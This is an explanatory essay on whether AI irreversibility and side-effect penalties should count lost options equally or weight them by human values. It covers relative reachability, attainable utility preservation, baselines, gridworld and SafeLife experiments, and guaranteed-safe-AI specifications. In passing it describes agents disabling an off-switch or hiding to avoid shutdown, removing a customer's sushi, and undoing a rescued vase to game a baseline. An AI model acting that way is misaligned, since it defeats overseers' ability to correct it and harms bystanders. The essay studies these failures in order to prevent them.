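# Should a measure of irreversibility count all lost options equally, or weight them by what people care about?

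## What it means to lose an option

In AI safety, a measure of irreversibility is a formula for how much an artificial agent's actions have permanently closed off. Researchers want one because designers can rarely list everything a machine should leave alone while doing a task. For example, a robot crossing a room quickly may break a vase that stands on the shortest path, and a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Nobody can undo either, but only the broken vase is unwanted, because the first robot could have gone around it.

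The pair of examples comes from a 2018 DeepMind paper by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. In *AI Safety*, a plain-language post about that work, Krakovna (2018) calls a disruption of the environment a side effect when the agent did not need it to reach its objective. Breaking the vase is therefore a side effect, and breaking the eggs is not. Designers usually handle side effects by hand, adding a penalty for each one they notice. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues object that this is tedious and does nothing about damage that nobody foresaw. They compare the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything an action does not change. A general rule would be better, and an obvious candidate is that an agent should not destroy options it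 cannot restore. Stating that rule mathematically requires a model that defines "option".

### States, actions and reachability

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A state is a complete description of one way the world could be, at the model's level of detail. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$.

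In a simple example, a robot is in a kitchen with one egg and one vase. Each object is either intact or broken, so there are four possible states. The robot can break either object or do nothing, but it cannot repair anything. Both objects start intact, so the robot can reach all four states.

Reachability puts a number on "within reach". Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

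$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a second discount factor, above 0 and at most 1. One way to read the formula is to imagine a prize of 1 for arriving at $y$, which shrinks by the factor $\gamma_r$ with every step of delay. $R(x;y)$ is then the largest prize the agent can expect if it does its best. If $\gamma_r = 1$, delay costs nothing, and $R$ is simply the highest achievable probability of ever arriving.

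Suppose that $\gamma_r = 0.9$ in the kitchen and that each breakage takes one step. From the start, the state with a broken egg and a whole vase has reachability 0.9, and the state with both broken has reachability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The starting state has reachability 0 from either of these states, because no sequence of actions makes a broken egg whole. An action is irreversible if it makes some reachable state unreachable, so breaking the egg and breaking the vase are both irreversible.

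From here it is a short step to a measure of damage. The unreachability measure is

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state the agent has brought about by time $t$ and $s'_t$ is a state chosen for comparison. It equals 0 if the two are the same and 1 if there is no way back. Without discounting, and if every outcome is certain, an agent incurs a positive score only by doing something irreversible. With discounting, inconvenience counts too: a robot that has carried the vase five steps away scores $1 - 0.9^5$, about 0.41, even though it could carry the vase back.

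The reversibility criterion requires an AI system to keep the starting state, or some other named state, reachable. It entered this debate from research on safe exploration, where researchers worry that a robot learning by trial and error will get stuck or break. In some of those methods, the agent rejects any action that would make its starting state too hard to reach.

### The baseline, and the price of leaving it

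The comparison state $s'_t$ is called the baseline, and the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of measure. The obvious baseline is the starting state, which works as long as only the agent changes the world. It works badly at a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a customer who eats a dish makes the starting state unreachable. An agent with the job of keeping that state reachable therefore has a reason to take the dish away. The evidence for this is mixed. Krakovna reported in June 2018 that an agent with a reversibility penalty did remove the sushi, but the revised paper found no such behaviour under the unreachability measure, because in that toy restaurant the starting state became unreachable whatever the agent did. The usual remedy is to compare with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, so that the agent isn't penalised for the customer's meal. But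 under this inaction baseline, an agent with the task of rescuing a vase from the belt can collect its reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have been smashed had the agent done nothing. A stepwise version avoids that by comparing only with what would have happened had the agent skipped its latest action. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define outside toy worlds. For a car on a winding road it means a crash, and a measure that uses the crash as its baseline would not count spilled coffee as a loss.

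Given a measure and a baseline, a designer can enforce the result in two ways. A hard constraint forbids the agent to make the baseline unreachable, full stop. Under such a constraint the cook never makes an omelette, however large the reward for one. A penalty is more forgiving. The agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

at each step, the reward for its task minus the measured deviation times a factor $\beta$ that the designer sets. The hope is that some value of $\beta$ separates the two examples. Say that an omelette is worth 50, that the shortcut through the vase saves 1, that $\beta$ is 10, and, to keep the sums short, that the penalty falls due once, at the end of the task. A robot that only has to cross the room gains 1 and loses 10 if it breaks the vase, so it walks round. A robot that has to cook gains 50 and loses 10, so it breaks the egg. So far the penalty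 does just what the designer wanted.

### Two defects

Suppose the robot that cooks also crosses the room. Cooking and walking round the vase earns $50 - 10 = 40$. Cooking and walking through the vase earns $50 + 1 - 10 = 41$. Breaking the egg has already made the starting state unreachable, so the measure is at its maximum of 1 and breaking the vase adds nothing to it. A robot that maximises reward therefore breaks the vase. Raising $\beta$ lowers both totals equally, so it does not help unless $\beta$ is so large that the robot gives up cooking. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect", in which an agent that has taken one necessary irreversible action has no incentive to avoid others.

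The measure also does not account for the size of the loss. The sums above would be identical if, instead of breaking one vase, the robot saved one point by breaking a hundred vases or starting a fire. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) compare breaking an egg with setting the kitchen on fire, and note that a reward for reversibility is the same for both.

The baseline explains only part of this problem. A stepwise baseline moves the comparison state along with the agent, so a vase that breaks after the egg incurs a new penalty. The penalty still doesn't account for the size of each loss. The robot receives a penalty of $3\beta$ for breaking three eggs in three separate steps, but at most $\beta$ for a kitchen fire it starts in a single step.

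Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support the algebra. They tested the measure in gridworlds, simple environments where an agent moves from square to square. In one of them, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses a point with each move. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still move it. An agent with the unreachability penalty took the corner route under all three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction), even with the best of eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300. Pushing the box to the right is also irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent can push the box back but ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore score 1 for unreachability, so the agent takes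 the shorter one.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna partly concedes that the box world is rigged, but she thinks it still shows that reversibility comes in degrees. The results of the 2020 paper support her, since they include a task that is irreversible for a more substantial reason. The agent collects coins, which vanish on collection, and boxes stand in the way. Agents with a reward for reversibility caused as many side effects as agents with no safety term, on average 2 per episode with two boxes and 3 with three. In a plain vase world, where the task required nothing irreversible, the same reward cut side effects from 1 to 0. So the criterion works only when the agent can do its task without irreversible steps, which excludes most cooking and a good deal of surgery and construction.

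These worlds are very small, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But the failure follows from the formula, so a bigger world would not fix it. Krakovna and colleagues propose a remedy called relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all states instead of measuring it for just one.

### Why the idea seemed worth saving

A rule about lost options appeals to people who want to define safety formally and then prove that a machine complies. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with that aim, built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. In the kitchen, the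 world model would be the four states and what each action does to them. The specification might be that the vase survives with a probability of at least 99.9%, and the verifier would check the robot's policy against it. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, so if the modeller left out a cat, the proof would not account for what the cat might do.

The specification is the part that involves human values. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways to obtain one by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

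| Level | Where the safety specification comes from |
|---|---|
| 0 | There is none |
| 1 | A pool of human judges goes by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks that link human concepts to physical states |
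| 5 | Parts that an AI system composes and humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

Engineers already work at level 3, for instance when they bound the probability that a robot collides with something. Level 7 is full value specification, which means stating what people want formally and completely enough for a machine to act on, and the paper gives many reasons to expect trouble well before that point. Even "harm" is hard to define. Roughly, the paper's appendix defines an event as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default when an alternative event would have led to a better one. To apply this definition, somebody has to assign a utility to every outcome and choose the default. Learning such utilities from human behaviour is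 hard because most kinds of data fit many different reward functions, and more data of the same kind does not settle which is right. A convenient proxy for harm may track it well in ordinary life but stop doing so once a powerful system optimises against the proxy.

The reversibility criterion refers only to states, actions and transition probabilities, which a world model already contains. Its value also stays between 0 and 1. This suits the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, who want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. They also discuss "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety, such as the AI system having no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Reversibility is not among their examples. It probably belongs with the weaker conditions they mention, which make a system safer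 but don't guarantee safety, because plenty of harm is reversible. Krakovna concedes that people may care about effects that take away no future options.

Even so, a weaker condition may be more useful than a perfect one that nobody can write down. On AXRP, Krakovna described research on side effects as "minimalistic value alignment". She thought that human values are complicated and hard to specify, but that it might be easier to capture some general heuristic, such as low impact, about what people do not want. An agent held to it might not do quite what people hoped, but it would at least not convert the Earth into paperclips (the stock example of a machine that pursues a trivial goal without limit). If that is right, designers could stop well below level 7 and still rule out the worst outcomes.

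The main attempt to build the verification machinery itself is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). As of May 2026, the programme is developing an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents produce formally verified software and models, with cybersecurity as its first application, and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis from that month, gives an example of a specification that limits how likely a harmful outcome may become, measured against a "do-nothing counterfactual". This is an inaction baseline, and using it in this specification still requires someone to define "harmful".

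Some researchers hold that a neutral measure, which uses no information about what people care about, can be useful for safety if it counts lost options equally across enough states or goals. Others argue that equal counting gives a broken egg the same score as a broken heirloom. They hold that only a weighted measure, which counts each loss in proportion to its importance to people, is worth enforcing, even though someone must then supply the weights.

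## The case for counting every state equally

The best argument for keeping human values out of the measure is that the measure is useful only when the robot's reward fails to capture those values. If designers could write down everything people care about, or a machine could learn it reliably, the reward would already penalize breaking the vase, and nobody would need a separate penalty for lost options. In 2018 Alex Turner, who later developed attainable utility preservation (a penalty on changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals), listed properties that a good measure should have. One was that the measure be "value-agnostic", meaning that an agent can calculate it without a lot of complicated information about what humans want.

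Turner gave two reasons. The first was that a penalty based on people's values can fail along with the reward. Suppose the kitchen robot learns people's values by watching them, and wrongly concludes that nobody minds about vases. If its reward and its penalty both rely on that conclusion, neither protects the vase, and the penalty fails in exactly the case the designer added it for. The second was that building a measure that reliably tracks how good or bad each change is for people is as hard as value specification itself, because a designer who had one could drop the original task, tell the agent to do as well as possible by the measure, and have an aligned machine. That designer would have little further use for a count of lost options.

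Both arguments establish somewhat less than full neutrality. The risk of shared failure is a reason not to take the penalty from the same source as the reward, but that risk is smaller for a designer with two independent sources. The difficulty argument applies to a measure that is reliable about values in general. A designer can write a rough note that heirlooms matter more than eggs without solving value specification, though the note would not align anything. Turner accepted that a designer might rely only a little on a vaguely correct picture of human preferences, but added that the measure would then be wrong at least to the extent that the picture was.

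An early objection to the list used the game of Go as an example. If people had cared enormously about human supremacy at board games, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe, and a measure that ignores values could not have detected it. Turner answered that human goals are not of this form. A program that wins at Go leaves people free to switch it off and carry on playing, whereas real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals. Another reader replied that some goals might have this form, such as never causing an instance of extreme suffering. The case for a value-agnostic measure therefore includes the claim that what people would call a disaster nearly always closes off a great many options. That seems right for most disasters, though not all.

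In July 2020 Turner added a note to the list saying that he no longer endorsed this way of grading measures, and referred readers to *Reframing Impact*, his later series of essays. The note did not retract the two arguments. The list had an obvious weakness, which a reader had pointed out in 2018. A penalty so heavy that the agent never does anything satisfies most of the items. Turner still hoped that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective", meaning the agent's own objective, which may be imperfect. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, a response to the series, quotes this suggestion but is sceptical of using impact measures this way. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still expressed a similar hope, close to Krakovna's "minimalistic value alignment".

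### From one state to all of them

Turner's own example of a measure that would qualify was the share of initially accessible states that are still accessible. Relative reachability is almost exactly that. In its simplest form, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, the first version of their paper, give for worlds without chance, it is the number of states that the agent could reach from the baseline but cannot reach from where it is now. The later formula is

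$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. Take any state $s$. $R(s'_t; s)$ is how reachable $s$ would be from the baseline state, and $R(s_t; s)$ is how reachable it is from the state the agent has actually brought about. The difference is the reachability that the agent's behaviour has cost. The sum repeats this for every state in the model, and dividing by $|S|$, the number of states, turns the total into an average between 0 and 1. (The first version of the paper left out the division.)

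The "max" replaces any negative difference with zero, so a state that has become easier to reach can't cancel a loss elsewhere. Without this step, a robot that smashed a vase and also unlocked a cupboard might get no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar objection to empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. If designers penalised a fall in empowerment, the agent could cut off some states, open others to compensate, and avoid the penalty.

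The one-sidedness also helps with the vase on the conveyor belt. Under relative reachability without discounting, the agent has no reason to put the rescued vase back. It can still reach the state in which the vase is broken, along with every other state it could have reached by doing nothing, so the score is 0. With heavy discounting and a long task, the problem could return, because the small penalty for delay would add up over many steps.

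Krakovna's and Turner's groups each generalised the formula, and Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the form their measures share as

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

This is the value-difference form. Each $x$ is a source of value, roughly a goal that somebody might have. $V_x(s)$ is how well the agent could do by that goal if it started from state $s$, $f$ is a rule for turning a difference into a penalty, and $w_x$ is the weight of goal $x$ in the total. To recover relative reachability, let there be one goal for each state, "get to $x$", with a prize of 1 for arriving. $V_x(s)$ is then just the reachability $R(s; x)$. Let $f$ keep losses and drop gains, and set every weight to

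$$w_x = \frac{1}{|S|}$$

In the kitchen example, each of the four states gets a weight of 1/4. Attainable utility has the same form, but it uses a chosen list of reward functions instead of states and penalises gains as well as losses.

In this form, neutrality is a choice to weight every state equally. Equal weights follow naturally when a designer knows nothing about which states matter, and so has no reason to give one more weight than another. They also don't have to be learned, so a learning system can't get them wrong. Krakovna and colleagues used equal weights as their default but never claimed that these match what people want. They observed in the first version that people often value some states much more than others, and they allowed for unequal weights.

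### The box world again

The box world, where the unreachability measure failed, was the main early test of whether counting all the states does any better. The corner route leaves the agent with 45 points, and the route that pushes the box to the right leaves it with 43. The designers scored the runs by a rule hidden from the agent, which took off another 10 points if the box ended in a corner, so the two routes scored 35 and 43. The penalty only has to make up the 2-point gap in the agent's own reward, but the unreachability penalty can't.

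Relative reachability also penalizes a push into the corner for the loss of every state in which the box is anywhere else. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by tabular Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which the agent keeps a table of estimated future rewards for every action in every state. They repeated each set-up with 20 random seeds. On a scale where 0 is the level of the corner route and 1 is the best possible, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored near 1, while unreachability scored 0.

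The test conditions were favorable. The researchers computed the penalties with full knowledge of the environment and chose the best $\beta$ for each measure using the score that the agent could not see. The result does establish that a neutral count can distinguish a large irreversible change from a small one. But it provides little evidence on whether the count should be neutral. The box world contains only one object that the agent can spoil, so the experiment can't show how equal weights handle losses of different importance.

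The full formula is also hard to compute. It needs the reachability of every state from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not tractable beyond gridworlds. A room with a hundred breakable objects already has $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$. Krakovna and colleagues suggest calculating the penalty over a set of representative states that the agent knows, but they warn that an agent still learning its surroundings would not be penalized for closing off states it had not yet discovered. Later methods use samples. Lindner and colleagues point out that the practical versions of attainable utility and of the reward for future tasks both test whether the agent can reach certain states, which amounts to sampling from the full count. Someone must still choose how to sample. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper on future tasks left the choice of tasks for later work and mentioned learning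 it from human feedback as one possibility.

### The count in the kitchen

The kitchen example has few enough states to check them all. It uses the starting state as the baseline and leaves out discounting, so a state is either reachable or not. Once the egg is broken, the robot can no longer reach the two states in which the egg is whole. It can still reach the present state, in which only the egg is broken, and the state in which the vase is broken too.

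| What the robot has broken | States still reachable | States lost | Relative reachability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The egg | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The vase | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

Krakovna and colleagues work through the same four-state world in an appendix, but with two vases, and they also get 1/2 for breaking one. Replacing one vase with an egg changes none of the numbers, because the formula doesn't include what kind of object each one is.

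Still, the count avoids the "what the hell effect" that made the unreachability measure fail. With the same figures as before, cooking and walking round the vase now earns $50 - 10 \times 0.5 = 45$, while cooking and walking through it earns $51 - 10 \times 0.75 = 43.5$, so the robot walks round.

The repair is weaker than it looks, though. What follows is arithmetic from the formula, and none of the papers reports it as a finding. Suppose there are $n$ objects, each intact or broken, and the robot can break any of them but repair none. There are $2^n$ states, all reachable at the start. After $k$ breakages the robot can reach only $2^{n-k}$ of them, so the score is

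$$1 - \frac{2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 1 - 2^{-k}$$

The score doesn't depend on how many objects are in the room. Breaking one vase scores 0.5, two 0.75, three 0.875, and a hundred almost exactly 1, so breaking a hundred scores just under twice as much as breaking one. The penalty grows with each further irreversible effect, as Krakovna and colleagues asked, but each breakage adds only half as much as the one before.

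This brings the old problem back as the number of eggs grows. If the omelette takes three eggs, then at $\beta = 10$ the robot earns 41.25 by walking round the vase and 41.625 by walking through it, so it breaks the vase. A higher $\beta$ fixes that case, but if $\beta$ is too high, the penalty for the eggs exceeds the 50 points for the omelette and the robot stops cooking. With one egg, any $\beta$ between 4 and 100 gives an omelette and a whole vase. The range is roughly 16 to 57 with three eggs and 32 to 53 with four. With five eggs, saving the vase requires a $\beta$ above 64 and cooking requires one below about 52, so no value does both. A stepwise baseline doesn't help here, because the penalties for successive breakages (half of $\beta$, then a quarter, then an eighth) add up to the same totals.

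The shrinking comes from taking a plain average over states, and defenders of equal counting have a good answer, which is to take a logarithm instead. The share of states that survive $k$ breakages is $2^{-k}$, and $-\log_2(2^{-k}) = k$, so each breakage would add one unit to the penalty, and a hundred broken vases would count a hundred times as much as one. This measure is as neutral as the original, and it also assigns one unit each to the egg and the vase.

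### What the penalty scale can do

Defenders of neutral measures usually reply to the egg and vase examples that the measure doesn't have to reflect that an omelette is worth an egg, because the task reward already does. The designer then only has to find a suitable scale $\beta$, as in the first omelette example.

Suppose $\beta$ is 30 and the omelette is worth 50 points. Breaking the egg incurs a penalty of $30 \times 0.5 = 15$, so the robot gains 35 points by cooking, and it cooks. Now suppose the vase is a family heirloom standing in the only doorway to the next room, where the robot has a task that is also worth 50 points. Breaking the vase incurs the same penalty of 15, so the robot again gains 35 points and breaks it.

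Tuning $\beta$ can't separate the two cases. To save the heirloom, the designer has to raise $\beta$ above 100, and at that level the robot won't break an egg either, because two losses with the same count always get the same penalty. Lindner and colleagues mention that, in optimisation theory, a penalty with a given scale often leads to the same behaviour as a cap on the total amount penalised. The scale is then the rate at which the achievable reward rises as the cap is relaxed. In the kitchen, a cap of 0.5 lets the robot break one object, whether it is an egg or the heirloom.

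The reply is stronger when the robot can go around the object. If the heirloom vase stands beside the path instead of in the doorway, a robot with $\beta = 30$ will give up as much as 15 points of reward to avoid it, even if nobody has told the robot that the vase is precious. The main strength of a neutral measure is that it protects things the designer never thought of, provided that the robot can spare them without losing much reward. The drawback is that the robot will also give up as much as 15 points to avoid stepping on an egg.

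One could also defend the robot in the doorway. Krakovna and colleagues set out to penalise an effect if and only if it is unnecessary for the objective, and breaking the heirloom was necessary for this one. On that reading, the measure worked, and the mistake was to offer 50 points for a task that wasn't worth an heirloom. Turner was unhappy with the requirement because he thought it left much of the difficulty in defining "necessary". If the designer lowers the reward to 10, the robot leaves the heirloom alone. But the designer then has to know that the heirloom is in the doorway and what it is worth, and a general measure was meant to protect things without that knowledge.

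Finding a workable $\beta$ is hard even where one exists. A designer would naturally start with a scale so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that if the designer lowers the scale in fixed steps, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing damage. In the kitchen with four eggs, a designer who started at 100 and came down in steps of 25 would try 75, where the robot still does not cook, then 50, which happens to work. A designer who started at 90 and came down in steps of 30 would try 60, where the robot does not cook, then 30, where it cooks and breaks the vase. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, since the agent might foresee some long-term effects that people cannot.

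Lindner and colleagues also give an example in which raising the penalty's scale, $\beta$, makes matters worse. An AI system runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to output, minus a penalty for the mass of waste released compared with an idle plant. Several reactions make the same product, but some release harmless waste such as oxygen and others release something toxic. Suppose two reactions are equally productive, and the toxic one releases one kilogram of waste while the harmless one releases three. The system prefers the toxic reaction at every positive value of $\beta$, and raising $\beta$ widens that reaction's advantage until the penalty is large enough to shut the plant down. This penalty is based on mass rather than reachability, but it is neutral in the same way, because it measures how much has changed without accounting for whether anyone would mind.

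## The case for testing against many arbitrary goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) also keeps human values out of the measure, but it uses goals instead of counting states. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give an agent a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that play no part in its task, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. The goals don't have to be things that anyone wants, and in the experiments the researchers drew them at random.

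Turner and colleagues start from the fact that designers make mistakes and then correct them. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, it does little harm, because the designers can fix its reward function and try again. But if it wrecks an expensive machine on the way, fixing the reward function won't undo the damage. The robot therefore needs to stay able to pursue the correct goal before anyone has specified it. Turner and colleagues think this is possible because an action that interferes with one goal often interferes with others. The machine can make many kinds of widget, so damaging it interferes with many goals, probably including the correct one. If so, an agent that stays able to pursue a varied set of goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one, "even without knowing anything about it".

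### The penalty

For an auxiliary goal $R_i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues only $R_i$, as well as it can. Let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The difference between $Q_i(s,a)$ and $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ is how far the action changes the agent's prospects for that goal, and the penalty adds up the sizes of these differences over all $n$ goals:

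$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The units of a reward function are arbitrary. Doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty without changing anything in the world. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total that the agent could expect after doing nothing, $\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, which works as long as the auxiliary rewards are positive. With $\beta$ again as the weight on the penalty, the agent receives

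$$R(s,a) - \beta\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

Suppose the robot in the kitchen has two auxiliary goals, and ignore discounting. The first goal gives a reward of 1 if the vase ends up whole, and the second gives a reward of 1 if both objects end up broken. If the robot does nothing, it can still achieve either goal, so the scale is 2. Breaking the vase rules out the first goal, so the penalty is 1, and at $\beta = 10$ the robot loses 5 points. Breaking the egg rules out neither goal, so the robot loses nothing. If the first goal were about the egg, the robot would lose 5 points for breaking the egg and none for breaking the vase.

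Relative reachability ignores gains, but AUP penalises them as heavily as losses, even though nobody minds if the agent becomes better at pursuing the correct goal. Penalising gains discourages the agent from avoiding shutdown. If the agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing, hiding somewhere in the factory improves its prospects for almost every auxiliary goal, because it can't pursue any goal once it is off. A measure that counts only losses would give hiding a score of 0. AUP gives it a large penalty, which helps the designers keep their chance to correct the agent. The drawback is that AUP also penalises harmless gains, such as freeing a jammed door, because the formula doesn't distinguish between removing an obstacle and avoiding shutdown.

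Comparing an action with a single skipped action can also make the penalty too small. Suppose a switch will turn the agent off unless the agent disables it within two steps. After skipping the first chance, the agent still has the second, so its prospects are almost as good as if it had acted at once. In Turner and colleagues' example, the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1, but comparing with actual shutdown would make it $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the $\gamma$ of 0.996 they used. To fix this, they have the agent simulate several further steps of inaction in both cases before comparing them.

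### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points if it caused the side effect, but it could not observe this penalty. By default, AUP used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The main AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. The researchers also tested a version that learned by trial and error without a model, and versions with one design choice changed.

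| World | Side effect | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing | No penalty |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | No penalty; relative reachability; AUP without a model; AUP with a starting-state baseline; AUP counting only losses |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Relative reachability; AUP with an inaction baseline |
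| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with a starting-state baseline |

The full version of AUP passed all five tests and relative reachability failed two. This is weak evidence that measuring goals works better than measuring states, because Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's advantage to its stepwise baseline and to counting gains as well as losses. They expect that relative reachability would also pass every test with those two changes. Like the box world, each test contains only one thing to spoil, so the results can't be used to compare losing an heirloom with losing an egg.

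In the crate world, the agent needed only five goals. If goals were unrelated, a designer might have to draw an enormous number before one of them resembled "don't have side effects". Turner and colleagues take the small number as support for their view that prospects for different goals rise and fall together.

### One goal in a much larger world

Those worlds had dozens of states, while *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used worlds with billions, in a test suite called SafeLife. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward by building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The green cells, which are fragile, don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the final arrangement of green cells differs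 from the one that would have developed without the agent.

Random rewards for individual states would be too hard to learn at this size, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal. The agent took random actions for 100,000 steps, and the researchers then trained a neural network to compress what the agent had seen into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. They compared the resulting agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

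| Task | Side effects relative to the agent without a penalty | Task reward relative to the agent without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Using just one goal helped, which is surprising because nobody chose that goal for its content. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns lowers the agent's prospects for most goals, so almost any single goal can represent the rest. Some of their other results fit this explanation less well. A random projection of the screen, which is closer to an arbitrary goal than a learned summary is, cut side effects by 48% in the task with yellow cells but only slightly in the other tasks. The agent also performed poorly with four or eight auxiliary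 goals, although more goals had led to fewer side effects in the small gridworlds. The researchers had no firm explanation for these results. Perhaps the learned summary helped because it captured what varied most on the screen. If so, the goal was hardly arbitrary, even though it was free of human values.

An agent with a cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random yellow cells, but it earned less reward. In the task with yellow cells, it usually earned none. SafeLife's side-effect score also treats all green cells alike, so none of them matters more than the rest, as an heirloom would.

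Turner later added a more general caution to his post about *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The post describes reward functions as specifying goals. He now calls this a misconception because he thinks reward shapes what training builds into a system rather than giving the system a goal. If he is right, a penalty with good mathematical properties may still produce an agent that doesn't care about the penalty.

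### Goals as later tasks

AUP doesn't explain why anyone should care about a random goal. Krakovna and colleagues offer a reason in their 2020 paper: people may want the agent to do something else afterwards, in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. Designers then don't have to define side effects, only the tasks that might come next. The agent receives a bonus for staying able to do them:

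$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is $i$, and $V_i(s)$ is how well the agent could do that task starting from $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that, so $1-\gamma$ acts as the chance that the current task ends at any given step. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, so $V_i(s)$ is that state's reachability from $s$. Every state is equally likely to be the next goal, so $F(i) = 1/|S|$.

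On its own, this bonus would encourage the agent to take the sushi away from the customer, since a later task might require it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing until now and then pursues the same goal. The first agent gets the bonus only when both agents have reached the goal, so it gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. In the sushi world, the agent interfered in every episode without this condition and in none with it. The agent also caused no side effects in the vase world, the box world or the coin world with two boxes. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but a neural-network approximation averaged about 1 side effect, compared with 3 for an agent with no safety term.

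Krakovna and colleagues also disagree with Turner about the baseline. Suppose a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With a stepwise baseline and simulated inaction, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the robot has no reason to close the door behind it. They avoid this problem by comparing the robot with an agent that has done nothing since the start.

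They prove that when every outcome is certain, the filtered bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. So if all later tasks in the kitchen are equally likely, the method counts all lost options equally, and the egg and the vase carry the same penalty. The method is useful because it shows that equal weights assume people are as likely to want any one state next as any other, which is hard to believe in a kitchen.

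### What Turner was trying to protect

Turner would say that this is the wrong test. Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) uses a bucket of water to argue that reversibility depends on what people care about. Turner replied in the comments that AUP "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility". In his view, the agent doesn't have to be able to restore the world exactly, as long as it doesn't "catastrophically reappropriate our power" and people can still get it to do what they want. AUP measures the agent's own abilities as a stand-in for whether people keep that power.

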